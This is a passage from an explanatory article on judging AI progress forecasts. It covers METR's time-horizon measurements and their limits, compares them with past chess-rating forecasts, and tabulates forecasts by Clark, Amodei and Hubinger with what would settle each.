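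Changing the tasks can alter the trend as well as individual results. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These changes made progress look faster. The Swedish chess association also had to correct its scale, but it could use games against people to do so.

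The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Many jobs also require success more than half the time. METR does not publish a figure for 99% success, because that would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But METR finds that the trend for 80% success is very similar to the trend for 50%, so the lower standard probably has little effect on the estimated rate of progress.

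As models improve, testers need longer tasks and must pay skilled people to spend days on each one. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. Chess ratings did not have this problem until engines became too strong for human opponents, and by then people knew whether the forecasts had come true.

The most serious objection is that time horizons have no equivalent of Kasparov's rating of roughly 2800, which everyone knew a chess machine had to reach. No number of hours marks the point at which AI can replace a software engineer, let alone becomes dangerous. A forecaster can use the trend to predict the next measurement, but needs a separate argument to predict what will follow from it.

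### How to check a forecast

Readers can check a forecast without deciding whether the forecaster is sincere. They can look for the measurement it is based on and for the event that would show whether it was right.

| Forecast | Measurement behind it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Berliner, 1988: a machine champion by 1998 | About 20 years of ratings | A match against the champion |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, 2026: by the end of 2028, AI can probably build a better version of itself unaided | Time horizons are related, but do not measure this directly | A test, once people agree on what "better" and "unaided" mean |
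| Amodei, 2025: a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | None | Unclear, with no date or defined event |
| Hubinger, 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | None | A clear event, but survival would not refute it |

Clark's forecast comes closest to the chess forecasts that named a date. It has a deadline, and Clark would be clearly wrong if people were still doing most of the work of building new models in 2029. If AI did nearly all of it, people would argue about the result, much as they argued about Deep Blue.

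Hubinger's estimate is almost impossible to score. It implies about a 90% chance that everyone survives the decade. If someone else put that chance at 99%, survival would favour their estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Readers would not be alive to see the other outcome, so they have to judge such a warning by the argument for it.

A forecaster's record is also worth checking, though one accurate or inaccurate forecast proves little. Berliner's 1982 forecast was off by seven years, and his 1988 forecast was off by one. A long list of precise forecasts would be much better evidence, but few people have one.

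Finally, readers can ask whether people without the same stake agree, and whether they reached their view independently. The nonprofit groups suing the five companies do not profit from selling AI, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of their case for the danger rests on what the companies' own executives have said. METR's measurements are stronger evidence because METR tests the models itself.
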